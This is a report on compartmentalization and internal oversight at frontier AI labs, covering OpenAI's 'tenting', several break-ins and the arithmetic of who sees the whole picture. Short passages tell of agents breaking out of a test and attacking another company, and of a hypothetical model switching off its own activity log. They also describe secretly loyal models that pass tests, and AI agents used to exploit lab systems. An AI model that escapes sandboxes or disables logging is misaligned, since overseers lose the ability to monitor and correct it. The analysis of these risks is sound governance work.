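# Compartmentalization at frontier AI labs and who sees the whole picture

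## What compartmentalization is and why AI labs use it

Compartmentalization is the practice of dividing sensitive work into separate projects, or compartments, and giving only named people access to each one's information. It comes from military and intelligence work and is now used at frontier labs, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. OpenAI reportedly calls it "tenting" (McKay, *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*). Frontier labs have reason to worry about foreign spies, rival companies, thieves with stolen passwords and employees who talk too freely. If a lab has divided its work well, any one of these exposes only part of it. Compartmentalization also determines who inside the lab knows what, up to and including the board, so it is a matter of governance as well as security.

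### Need-to-know and being read in

Governments usually sort secrets by level, such as secret and top secret. If levels were the only control, a person with a high enough clearance could in principle read everything at that level. Compartments group information separately from its level. NIST, the US standards institute, defines compartmentalization in its glossary as a "nonhierarchical grouping of information" that controls access more finely than levels can.

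Access is need-to-know, meaning that a person gets information only if their task requires it, whatever their rank or trustworthiness. Under one definition in NIST's *need-to-know* entry, an authorized holder of the information decides whether another person requires that specific information for official duties. Under the US Department of Defense's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012), nobody has a need to know "solely by virtue of rank, title, or position". A clerk who files a project's papers therefore has access that a general with no task in the project does not. People with access must still request and share only what their assignment requires, and they lose access when the assignment ends.

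Being "read in" means being formally admitted to a compartment, a step the Department of Defense calls "indoctrination". Officials first confirm that the person has a need to know and meets the security standards. A security officer then describes the material in general terms, and the candidate signs a nondisclosure statement that binds for life. The officer explains the compartment itself only after the candidate signs. When the person leaves the compartment, they are debriefed and sign again. The officer records both the admission and the exit in a department-wide database, which gives the department a central record of who is in each compartment. A company that uses compartments does not automatically get such a record or a separate office to keep it.

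### What a lab protects, and how each part leaks

A frontier AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called model weights, plus a comparatively short program that uses them. The weights come from a training run, in which thousands of specialized chips process enormous amounts of text and other data, often for weeks or months. The program repeatedly makes a prediction, measures how wrong it was, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers count the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Labs allocate their chips in GPU-hours (one AI chip used for one hour), and a compute ledger records which job used how many GPU-hours and who authorized it. Shorter rounds of training afterwards teach the raw model to follow instructions or do specialist work, so one large run can produce a family of models.

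Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on preventing theft from the US research organization RAND, describes the weights as a developer's "crown jewels" because they embody its spending on data, methods and computing. A thief who gets them has the result of that spending without repeating it. But the thief has to copy a very large file, which gives the lab something definite to guard. The lab can keep the weights on a few servers and off every laptop, restrict the connections to those servers, and watch for large transfers.

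Methods are much harder to pin down. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and designs that make training cheaper or models better. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, call them algorithmic insights and divide them by where they act:

- in the main training run, for example a new model architecture or a better way to clean data
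- after it, for example a cheap technique that makes a finished model markedly more capable
- when the model is in use, for example a way to get the same answers from fewer chips

Such methods are very valuable. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months. Better methods alone therefore produced a nearly threefold gain each year.

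A method may exist at once as code, a design document, a chat message and a researcher's memory, so securing the code doesn't protect what the researcher remembers. A researcher who leaves can return every device and still know the idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights, most of them taken from earlier work on stealing model weights. The six they added include reading over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation, and hiring or questioning former employees, none of which would give anyone a copy of the weights.

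Some valuable ideas are short enough to leak in conversation. Someone could give away the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design on which modern language models rest, in an overheard phone call. Larger methods, such as a training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code, are harder to steal. Stolen weights are useful at once, whereas using a stolen method takes chips, data and skilled engineers. But a thief who has those may benefit from the method in every model they train from then on. Weights can also reveal some of the methods that went into them.

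Labs also guard facts about themselves, such as what an unreleased model can do, when the next large training run will start, and which line of research the leadership has decided to back. These facts leak most easily because someone can repeat them in one sentence without understanding the technology. They may be valuable to a competitor, an investor or a foreign government, though often only until the lab announces them.

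A lab cannot physically secure a conversation, so it can only control who is in a position to have one. This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalization as the central principle for protecting methods. They base this judgment mainly on consulting 20 experts and reviewing literature. They say its purposes are to limit the "blast radius", meaning how much a single compromise exposes, and to reduce the number of people who know all of an organization's most sensitive techniques.

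One illustration uses an invented company, where a researcher who selects training data wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on the mix of data. Without compartmentalization, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. Under a need-to-know rule, the head of the recipe team sends her a summary of how the data mix affects efficiency. She can do her job equally well either way, but with only the summary in her account, an intruder who takes it over does not get the recipe.

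### Whole-picture knowledge

Much of what a lab wants to keep secret concerns models the public has never used. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the lab, before or without public release. Employees might use such a model to write code, run experiments or help design its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, predicts that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them, and that some may never be released. Customers and outside researchers can test a released model themselves, but with an internal model they depend on what the lab chooses to tell them.

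Seeing the whole picture at a lab means knowing, across all its compartments, which models exist, what they can do, what work is under way, and who uses the models for what.

An AI lab has more models than the ones named on its website. It also has models still in training, variants with the usual safeguards removed, and old versions that someone has kept. A model inventory is a register of every model a lab has trained, is training or keeps, with each model's origin, tests and permitted users.

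Nobody can tell what a model can do by inspecting its weights, so someone has to test it, and the results for one variant may not hold for the next. A model might also have a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition, trained into it, to serve one person or group, and still pass ordinary tests.

The work under way includes training runs, research projects and the plans behind them. A compute ledger helps a reader track this work, but if an entry lists a million GPU-hours under a codeword, the reader learns only that something large is happening.

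The same model can clean up an engineer's code or look for weaknesses in another company's network, so even a perfect list of models would not show who uses them or for what.

Someone can know one of these things well and the others hardly at all. For example, a tester may understand a model better than anyone else in the company without knowing that a second one exists. An accountant may see every GPU-hour but have no idea what the chips produced.

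Several groups have some claim to know what a lab is doing. Executives have the most obvious claim, since they choose the projects and decide how many chips each gets. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him or her, and it can hardly judge management's performance without knowing what management is doing. Staff mostly have no claim to the whole picture, because they are deliberately told only what they need for their work. But they have an interest in knowing what their own piece is for, and together they hold most of the picture in fragments. Regulators may ask only for what the law entitles them to. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's, may be there only because the lab agreed to it. Stix and colleagues propose that labs share information about the capabilities, test results and safety measures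 of internal systems with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. Another possible claimant is a cross-compartment oversight officer, who is cleared for every compartment and checks the work but doesn't direct it.

None of these people would necessarily need the algorithmic secrets. A board member can know that a model exists, that it can break into well-defended computers, and that eleven people are allowed to use it, without knowing how the lab trained it. This reduces the conflict between secrecy and oversight but does not remove it, because unreleased capabilities and future plans are also secrets, and they are the ones an overseer most needs to know.

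### The central problem

Compartments mainly stop information from moving between teams. Reports still go up to the executives who approve the projects. An engineer who asks what the team next door is training is told she is not cleared to know, whether the project is a legitimate secret or something executives would prefer nobody examined. Directors and regulators rely heavily on what people inside the lab tell them, so compartments leave them with fewer well-informed people to ask. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Forethought's study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, says labs may well restrict employees' access to their strongest models as those models grow more dangerous. It adds that chief executives could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access for themselves and might be able to hide how capable the models are. A lab can set up compartments for honest reasons, to protect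 against real spies, and later find that only a handful of executives know all four parts of the picture. Because measures against outsiders can weaken the checks on the people at the top, Forethought wants a lab's security to hold against its own senior executives as well.

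## How AI labs restrict information internally

To keep a project secret, a lab has to control who joins it and who can open its chat channels and documents, read its code, enter the rooms where people discuss it, and use or copy the resulting model. Secret information usually passes through all of these, so one weak control can undermine the others. This section starts with OpenAI because journalists, a former engineer and the company itself have each described parts of its system.

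### Project clearance

In July 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company was developing its internal projects under tenting. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarizes the newspaper's report, tenting applied to key projects such as o1, a "reasoning" model that OpenAI developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. The restrictions covered conversation as well as code and data. According to McKay, only employees cleared for Strawberry could discuss it in shared parts of the office. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that tenting separated even senior staff from one another, which would fit the military rule that rank alone does not establish a need to know.

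According to McKay, OpenAI began tightening its rules in the summer of 2024 and went much further after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training one model to imitate the outputs of another. Tenting would do little to prevent distillation, which can work from answers that any customer can get. The episode may have made OpenAI more worried about Chinese rivals in general. The company told the *Financial Times* that it was not responding to any specific breach.

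The main complaint about tenting was that it was too coarse. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper. Suppose an engineer preparing servers needs to know how much memory a secret model will use. If the project is one big tent, her manager can either show her all of it, which exposes the whole project to one more person, or leave her to guess, which slows her down. The same person said that OpenAI had since started reading more people in on the things they needed but not on others. This is closer to real need-to-know, but somebody has to make far more decisions about who needs what. Neither SiliconANGLE nor McKay identifies who at OpenAI makes them. If project leaders do, the person running a secret project also chooses who may know about it.

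Someone also has to notice that a project is sensitive before the lab can restrict access to it. French-Owen (2025) joined OpenAI as an engineer in May 2024, stayed for about a year, and helped launch Codex, its coding agent. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, he writes that a handful of people would typically start building something without asking permission, and a team would form around them if it showed promise. He estimates that three or four Codex prototypes were circulating before the company decided to push for a launch. Work that starts this way could spend weeks in ordinary channels before anyone thinks of restricting it.

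### Chat and documents

OpenAI communicated almost entirely through Slack, a workplace chat service, and French-Owen received only about ten emails in his time there. The company had "a handful of slack workspaces with various permissions", and it guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely. Each workspace has its own members and chat channels. Ordinary members can usually read all of its public channels but need an invitation to a private one. A workspace that included most of OpenAI's employees, who numbered over 3,000 by the time he left, would therefore be a very large compartment.

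In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, then its flagship model. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, according to a Reuters report that The Indian Express carried in November 2026. If this is accurate, any employee could have read what the intruder took.

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company had kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. Some employees worried that a motivated outsider could find crucial information there. One was apparently Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who wrote a 2023 internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after the GPT-4 intrusion. OpenAI and one of the five people say the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

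Permissions don't help much when the software that enforces them has security flaws. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that independent researchers had recently found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications. The researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their findings.

Anthropic had a similar problem in October 2026. Cathedral Systems, a young security company founded by former members of the US government's cost-cutting office DOGE, broke into some of its internal systems. Cathedral's researchers had tried for a few days and failed, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Its AI agents then got in within 12 hours through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information,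 job offers and Slack messages. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that some of the messages concerned Anthropic's most advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. It said nobody had reached its source code or model weights, its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it shut off the access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of failing to disclose everything it had done. Both companies have an interest in how serious the breach sounds, because Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the findings for the *Washington Post*, thought Cathedral had found something significant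 and Anthropic could have done much better. It is unclear from the two companies' accounts how much the Slack messages revealed about the models.

A lab can restrict a research document to ten people, but those ten will also discuss it in meetings and messages. If an intruder can reach a meeting transcript through the sales software, restricting the document achieves very little.

### Code repositories

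OpenAI has stored most of its code in a single shared repository, or "monorepo". This is common at software companies because engineers can easily reuse and fix one another's work. It also makes it easier to move people between teams. French-Owen recalls asking the ChatGPT team for help with Codex and getting two experienced engineers the next day. That would be harder if each newcomer had to wait for permission to read the code.

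The drawback is that anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, according to the five people who spoke to Reuters. Need-to-know rules are supposed to prevent this. If any of a tented project's code was in the monorepo, an engineer outside the tent could have read it even though nobody was allowed to discuss the project with her. For a long time the repository had some accidental protection, because it was so dense and complicated that an intruder might struggle to find anything. The Indian Express points out that AI agents can now sift through that much material.

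OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said that the monorepo doesn't contain all of its code or critical details of its models, including the weights. People familiar with its architecture called the monorepo a large store of OpenAI's algorithmic secrets in a *Wall Street Journal* story, republished by Mint as *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, though they agreed that it probably doesn't hold the weights. Both descriptions could be true if the separate repositories hold the newest and most sensitive work while the monorepo holds years of accumulated methods, many of them still valuable to a competitor. Outsiders can't check how OpenAI divides its work between them.

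The story was about a break-in. In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security company, got as far as the monorepo by starting from OpenAI's public discussion forum:

1. On 23 July they found a bug in Discourse, the software that runs the forum, in the way it processed certain image files.
2. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to write code that would exploit the bug, and it failed. Anthropic then released Opus 5, which found a way by the next day.
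3. The attack gave them access to the forum's server, where they found users' authentication tokens, the strings of characters that keep a person logged in.
4. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some of them belonged to OpenAI employees.
5. Through an employee's ChatGPT account, they could read files in the monorepo and suggest changes to them.

To prove their access, the researchers proposed adding their company's name to a documentation file. They said they stopped once they realized they could reach sensitive data. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of information about private repositories and of code changes. The company reduced the forum tokens' permissions and revoked the affected ones. According to Infobae, the attack took under 72 hours and cost less than $3,000 in AI use, and OpenAI paid a reward of $6,500.

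Hacktron used the accounts of employees who already had permission to read the code, so it did not have to bypass the access rules. If OpenAI had limited access to its code by project, the same attack would have exposed only the projects of the employees whose tokens were on the forum's server.

### Rooms and offline machines

According to the 2025 reports, OpenAI also required fingerprint scans to enter certain areas and kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet. It blocked every outside connection on its internal systems unless someone had specifically approved it. This "deny-by-default" rule was at least a year old when the reports presented it as part of the new crackdown. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) already describes it as the policy for the company's research computers.

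These measures are good at stopping someone from sending out a large file, but they do much less to protect conversations. In October 2026, for example, prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who worked as an engineer at OpenAI, with trying to record conversations in an executive conference room. The allegations remain unproved.

According to the criminal complaint, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September, plugged into a USB port behind the room's television and wrapped in toilet paper to hide it. Investigators believe Alfozan put it there about two days earlier. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that executives used the room to discuss sensitive research, product plans and dealings with government agencies.

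Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room. It had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office allegedly recorded him near it about half a dozen times in September, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then installed a camera inside. Prosecutors say it filmed him entering on 5 October and checking behind the television. Later that day, security staff found a second recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

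The complaint also alleges that Alfozan used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities, calendars and executives' locations. The Indian Express, citing a court filing, adds that he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He allegedly also tried to find out which officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Reuters reports that he kept in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to hire him for a new AI company there. The complaint does not establish that the Saudi government directed any of this, and the authorities have not publicly established that any recording reached a foreign government. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

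If the allegations are true, the AI tool may be the more interesting part of the case. A company can reasonably let all staff open thousands of individually harmless documents, such as travel bookings, calendar entries and attendee lists, partly because nobody has time to read them all and piece them together. An AI tool that searches everything an employee is allowed to open can combine these documents to answer a question like "who is likely to be at this meeting?" without breaching any permissions. A lab that gives its staff such a tool therefore needs narrower permissions than before, and perhaps also a record of unusual questions.

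### Unreleased models

OpenAI's published rules are strictest for model weights. The 2024 post describes AccessManager, an internal service that handles permission requests. When a researcher requests access to the storage that holds model weights, the service sends the request to approvers named in that resource's policy, and more than one person must approve it. The permission expires after a set period unless someone renews it. OpenAI also had GPT-4 suggest narrower permissions so that people wouldn't request broad ones out of habit, and humans checked the result. According to the post, research sometimes requires exceptions to these rules, provided that other controls compensate for them.

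OpenAI still describes similar protections for unreleased weights. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal obligations in California and the European Union, lists encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor login, approval by several people and detailed logging. In a separate statement on security for its work with national governments, OpenAI promises "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its information systems, intellectual property and models.

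Requiring several approvals protects well against one stolen account or one dishonest researcher. It is a weaker check on a senior executive if the approvers all report to that executive. The engineers who maintain the permission system are another group to watch, since they can sometimes change the permissions themselves. At OpenAI, a dedicated team does this work. The OpenAI job advertisement *Software Engineer, Identity Infrastructure Engineering* describes the team as building the access controls for model weights, customer data and critical systems.

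An employee can query an unreleased model through a chat window without being able to copy its weights, so a lab needs rules about who may use a model as well as rules about who may access its weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguishes a research stage, in which staff train and test a model in closed environments, from internal deployment, and requires a safety review between the two. The review can establish whether a model is safe enough for employees to use, but which employees learn that the model exists and what it can do is a separate decision.

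Everyday practice appears to have been looser than these rules suggest. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) in which researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly.

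Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced standing privileges in its research environments in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. Standing privileges are permissions that a person holds even when not using them. Two years earlier, OpenAI had said that access to sensitive resources expired automatically. Perhaps that rule covered only a few resources, such as the model weights, and left many other permissions permanent.

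### How far practice matches the rule

OpenAI protects its model weights best. They have the most detailed rules, and neither the Hacktron break-in nor the recorder case produced evidence that anyone had accessed them. Methods have had much weaker protection. Tenting restricted who could talk about Strawberry, but the shared repository let many engineers see projects they weren't working on. Plans and executive discussions may be the least protected, if an engineer with no reason to be in the meeting room could repeatedly get near it and ask a company tool who would be meeting whom.

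OpenAI employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many day-to-day security decisions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. More recently, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, took charge of an effort to secure the company's internal systems. In August 2026 he moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources.

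After the October arrest, OpenAI's public announcements concentrated on finding weaknesses. On 2 November OpenAI said it was planning another internal "security sprint" with Cathedral, the company that had just broken into Anthropic, in which outside researchers would use OpenAI's models to attack its defences. It also more than quadrupled its rewards for reports of critical flaws and offered up to $172,000 for exceptional ones, according to a company post quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. By comparison, Hacktron received $6,500. These measures should make break-ins harder, but they would not have stopped an employee with a valid account from asking about executives' travel. Narrower permissions would help with that. OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive work, but it gives too little detail to show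 how much narrower permissions have become.

The Cathedral intrusion is evidence about Anthropic's business systems, but it doesn't show who at the company may join a secret research project or read its training code. Infobae argues that every AI lab is really two companies, one that builds models behind vault-like security and another that handles payroll and uses Slack like any ordinary firm. That description fits this case if Anthropic's account of what Cathedral reached is correct. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because Hacktron got from a public forum to the code. Reuters reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because open discussion helps produce breakthroughs.

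Google's best-known failure involved an engineer, Linwei Ding. In March 2024 the US Justice Department announced charges accusing him of copying AI trade secrets from the company's network to his personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information. The case shows that at least one insider could copy a great deal, but it doesn't show how Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, divides its projects today. None of these incidents or documents concerns Meta's superintelligence lab or xAI, so they are no basis for judging either one.

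## How splitting work limits leaks and leaves few people with the whole view

No frontier lab publishes how many people can see each of its projects, so the effect of compartments is easiest to work out for an invented company. The numbers below are round and arbitrary, and readers can substitute their own and repeat the calculation.

### A company with 12 projects

The company has 1,200 technical staff and 12 projects of equal size and value. Of the staff, 1,130 can see one project each. Another 60 can see two, perhaps because they look after a tool that both teams use. The remaining ten are executives, who can see all 12. To keep things simple, anyone who can see a project knows everything about it, and everyone else knows nothing.

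Suppose one person, picked at random, leaks everything they know. To find the average damage, count the pairings of a person with a project that the person can see. The single-project staff account for 1,130 pairings, the two-project staff for 120 (60 × 2), and the executives for another 120 (10 × 12). If everyone could see everything, there would be 14,400 pairings (1,200 × 12). The expected share of the company's secrets that leaks is therefore:

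(1,130 + 120 + 120) / (1,200 × 12) = 1,370 / 14,400 ≈ 9.5%

With no compartments, the same leaker would expose 100%.

| Who leaks | Number of such people | Share exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on one project | 1,130 | 8.3% |
| Someone on two projects | 60 | 16.7% |
| An executive | 10 | 100% |
| A random member of staff, on average | 1,200 | 9.5% |

The protection weakens quickly if several people leak, or if an intruder gets several accounts. In the July 2026 break-in, for example, Hacktron's researchers got into the ChatGPT accounts of multiple OpenAI employees, according to The Indian Express. At the invented company, a random account has about a 90.5% chance of lacking access to any given project. The chance that ten random accounts all lack access is only about 37% (0.905^10), so an intruder with ten accounts should expect to see about 63% of the company's secrets.

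The same permissions determine who can connect work across the company. Twelve projects make 66 possible pairs, and 60 people are on two projects each, which is slightly less than one person per pair. Adding the ten executives, about 11 people on average can connect any given two projects. The 60 people can cover at most 60 pairs, so at least six pairs have only the executives. Only the executives, who are less than 1% of the staff, can connect three or more projects.

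### A spy who picks the target

The 9.5% average is a fair guide to how much an accident would expose, such as an employee falling for a phishing email sent to everyone. A spy who can choose a target would go after an executive, who can see everything. Without an executive, the spy would need at least six other people to cover all 12 projects. If the spy wants only one project, compartments cut the number of useful recruits from 1,200 to roughly 114, but any of those 114 can still hand over as much about it as before.

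Communication networks have a similar weakness. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* found that removing up to 2.5% of the internet's nodes at random did not change how far apart the remaining nodes were, but the web abruptly broke into fragments when the best-connected 6.7% of its nodes were removed. The comparison is loose, because those networks lose connections while a lab loses secrets, but in both cases the average hides how much depends on a few points.

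Researchers who model covert groups calculate the share of the group that stays hidden after the authorities find one member, a measure very close to the leak calculation. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) explains that they score each possible network for secrecy and for how well it moves information, then look for the highest product of the two scores. If the authorities can intercept messages but are equally likely to find any member, the best network is a star, with one person in the middle whom everyone else deals with. If they are more likely to find well-connected members, rings and small cells do better.

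The economists Baccara and Bar-Isaac studied the same trade-off in criminal organizations in *How to Organize Crime* (2008). Members who confide in one another cooperate better, partly because a confidant gains the power to punish the member who confided. But if the police catch the confidant, they also catch that member.

Baccara and Bar-Isaac's 2006 working paper illustrates this with four criminals. A and B each have a 25% chance of being caught, while C and D run a higher risk. The least risky arrangement for A and B is to confide in each other. If C then confides in one of them, C is in trouble if the police catch either, since A and B know about each other. The chance of that is 7/16, or about 44%. C should therefore confide in D if D's risk is below 44%, which leaves the gang as two separate pairs. If D's risk is higher, C should confide in A or B, which gives the gang a hub.

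In general, when all members are about equally likely to be caught, the best structure is either separate pairs or no sharing at all. When their risks differ enough, the best structure is a hub made up of the one or two members the police are least likely to catch.

This theory is about criminals who share compromising facts about themselves, so it only partly fits an AI lab. Baccara and Bar-Isaac briefly mention legitimate firms, where sharing information widely may help the work but also makes staff more attractive to rivals. The condition on the hub still applies to labs, because concentrating knowledge in a few people makes sense only if they are hard to compromise. A lab's executives are well known, travel a lot and spend much of their time meeting outsiders. The person who allegedly hid a recorder at OpenAI put it in an executive conference room.

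On the other hand, a lab can protect the devices and offices of ten executives far better than those of 1,200 people. But a spy would need to compromise only one of the ten. If each executive had a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one being compromised would be about 18%.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

People can learn about restricted projects through gossip. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Buck says he often hears "great gossip" about one AI company from friends at another. Researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but others occasionally volunteer what seem to be important trade secrets. If rumour gave everyone at the invented company a tenth of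 the information about each project they can't see, the expected leak would nearly double, from 9.5% to 18.6%.

Staff also change teams and remember what they did before. Suppose each of the 1,130 single-project people has moved once. The permission system still lists one project for each of them, but they know two, and the expected leak rises to 17.4%. The number of people who can connect any given two projects rises from about 11 to about 28. Ordinary staff turnover therefore weakens security, but it also makes it more likely, without any policy, that someone outside the executive suite will notice a problem. The number who can connect any given three projects doesn't rise unless people move more than once or someone already on two projects moves.

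Secrets also lose value over time, which a single percentage can't show. When a company launches a product, colleagues and competitors can work out much of what the team behind it had been doing. Buck gives three examples of findings that labs once kept secret and outsiders now largely understand. One is the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how model size and the amount of training data should grow together. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew of them before DeepMind published them. A leak a week before publication would have been worth much less than one a year before.

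Some secrets are valuable only in combination. A recipe for training data, for example, may be of little use without the model design it was made for. According to *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018), a study of how companies keep research secret, multinationals sometimes deliberately give laboratories in countries with weak intellectual property law tasks that reach their full value only when combined with work done elsewhere. At the invented company, a random leaker has a 9.5% chance of knowing any one project but only a 0.9% chance of knowing both halves of a secret split between two, so compartments protect this kind of secret about ten times as well as the first figure suggests.

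But warning signs may also be recognizable only in combination. One team might be removing a model's safeguards, another training it to find flaws in software, and a third preparing to run thousands of copies. Each task could have an innocent explanation. Only someone who knows about all three can ask what they are for together, and at this company only an executive would know.

### What compartments cost

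An engineer on one project at the invented company can discuss her work with about 113 of her 1,199 colleagues. If her team finds out why a training run keeps crashing, the other 11 teams may each spend weeks working out the same thing. An executive could spot the duplication only if someone thought the problem important enough to mention in a report.

In *Keeping Organizational Secrets*, Liebeskind (1997) examines rules, pay schemes and structural isolation as ways for firms to protect secrets. Compartments are a form of structural isolation. Pay schemes include stock options that employees lose if they leave early, which give people who hold the knowledge a reason to stay. Liebeskind concludes that keeping secrets in these ways is "both difficult and costly", and expects the cost to strongly influence how firms organize themselves.

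Two later studies give some idea of the drawbacks. The first, *Knowledge protection in firms*, looked at HP Labs, the research arm of Hewlett-Packard. Staff complained about delay more often than about worse decisions or less creativity, the complaints the researchers had expected. In one software project, HP Labs put identifying tags into each copy of the source code so that it could trace a leak to the few people who had received that copy. The tags worked, but adding them slowed the distribution of the code and delayed the project.

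The evidence is thin, mainly interviews with five people at one site, but the point matters a great deal to AI labs. Companies profit from research largely by keeping it secret or by being first, and delay makes it harder to be first. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express. A lab in that position is likely to apply compartments unevenly and may drop them near a deadline.

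The second study, *Knowledge Behind Firewalls* by Ramkumar Ranganathan and three colleagues, has more data but is further removed from AI. It covers drug companies whose alliance partners competed with one another. Each partner worries that its secrets will reach a rival through the company they both work with, so it presses that company to separate its inventors. The researchers inferred this separation from the names on patents. In 2003, for example, Sangamo BioSciences' patents named 18 inventors, all linked through shared patents. A year later, the inventors had split into two groups with no links between them.

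The study covered 95 companies from 1996 to 2007. According to McCombs School of Business' *In Alliances, Information Firewalls Can Backfire*, a 1% drop in connectedness among a company's inventors came with a 1.33% drop in the quality of its inventions, measured by how often other companies' patents cited them, and a 1.53% drop in the company's ability to build on its own inventions. Inventors can drift apart for other reasons, and these percentages can't predict how much a 12-way split would harm an AI lab, but they suggest that the harm isn't limited to delays.

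Organizational secrets also create divides between the people who have to keep them and those who don't, according to *Secrets at work* (Slepian, Anicich and Halevy, 2024). This could make colleagues less likely to help one another informally, and informal help matters more when official channels are closed. One HP Labs engineer said that if the company was about to make a really bad mistake, he would tell a colleague restricted information to prevent it, while making clear that he shouldn't be doing so. This breaks the rules, but it is also how a compartmentalized company avoids some of its worst errors. It works only if the engineer knows whom to warn and trusts them.

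Safety staff probably lose the most, because their job is to look for problems in other people's work and they can't check a project they aren't allowed to see. If the invented company puts one safety tester on each of its 12 projects, every project gets some scrutiny, but nobody compares the results. Suppose testers on three projects each notice that a model occasionally switches off its own activity log. Each may reasonably treat it as a one-off fault, but someone who saw all three reports would suspect a common cause, such as a flaw in training data that the projects share. A central safety team could instead ask someone on each project to run its tests, but then project staff would be testing their own work, and the central team couldn't test a project it hadn't heard of.

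Some companies share information widely among their staff and record who reads what. HP Labs did this with most of its research, but closely guarded client and government information. Google's former leaders said the company shared virtually everything with employees by default, including information on almost every upcoming product. The risk is that an employee will take the files. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car division, alleged that the engineer Anthony Levandowski took more than 14,000 documents shortly before he left to start a competing company. A record of downloads can show who took the files, but by then someone else may already have them.

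### Other people with a wide view

Some employees below the executive level also do work that spans compartments, such as helping to divide chips among projects. At OpenAI, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, helps decide which ideas get computing power and ranks 300 internal research projects, according to the description of his interview in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). But an analyst who prepared such a ranking, or who managed the queue of jobs waiting for chips, could see the size and timing of every project without holding a senior post.

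System administrators, who run the storage and login systems, can often open files unrelated to their work, or change an account's permissions so that it can. But an administrator who could read all 12 projects may never have read one. Security investigators do read some of the material. They check records of who opened which file, and may also read messages during an investigation. But they start from a suspect or a suspicious event, so their knowledge of the projects is patchy.

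Whoever controls an AI assistant that searches the company's documents holds a newer position of this kind. To be useful to everyone, the assistant needs access to documents from all 12 projects, along with rules about what it may show to whom. The person who sets those rules could relax them for a single account. Anyone who reads the log of questions can also guess what people are working on without opening a document, for example if forty engineers ask about the same obscure chip fault in one week.

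The engineer in the recorder case allegedly used such a tool with only an ordinary employee's access. An administrator who can open every file could use the same tool to summarize all 12 projects.

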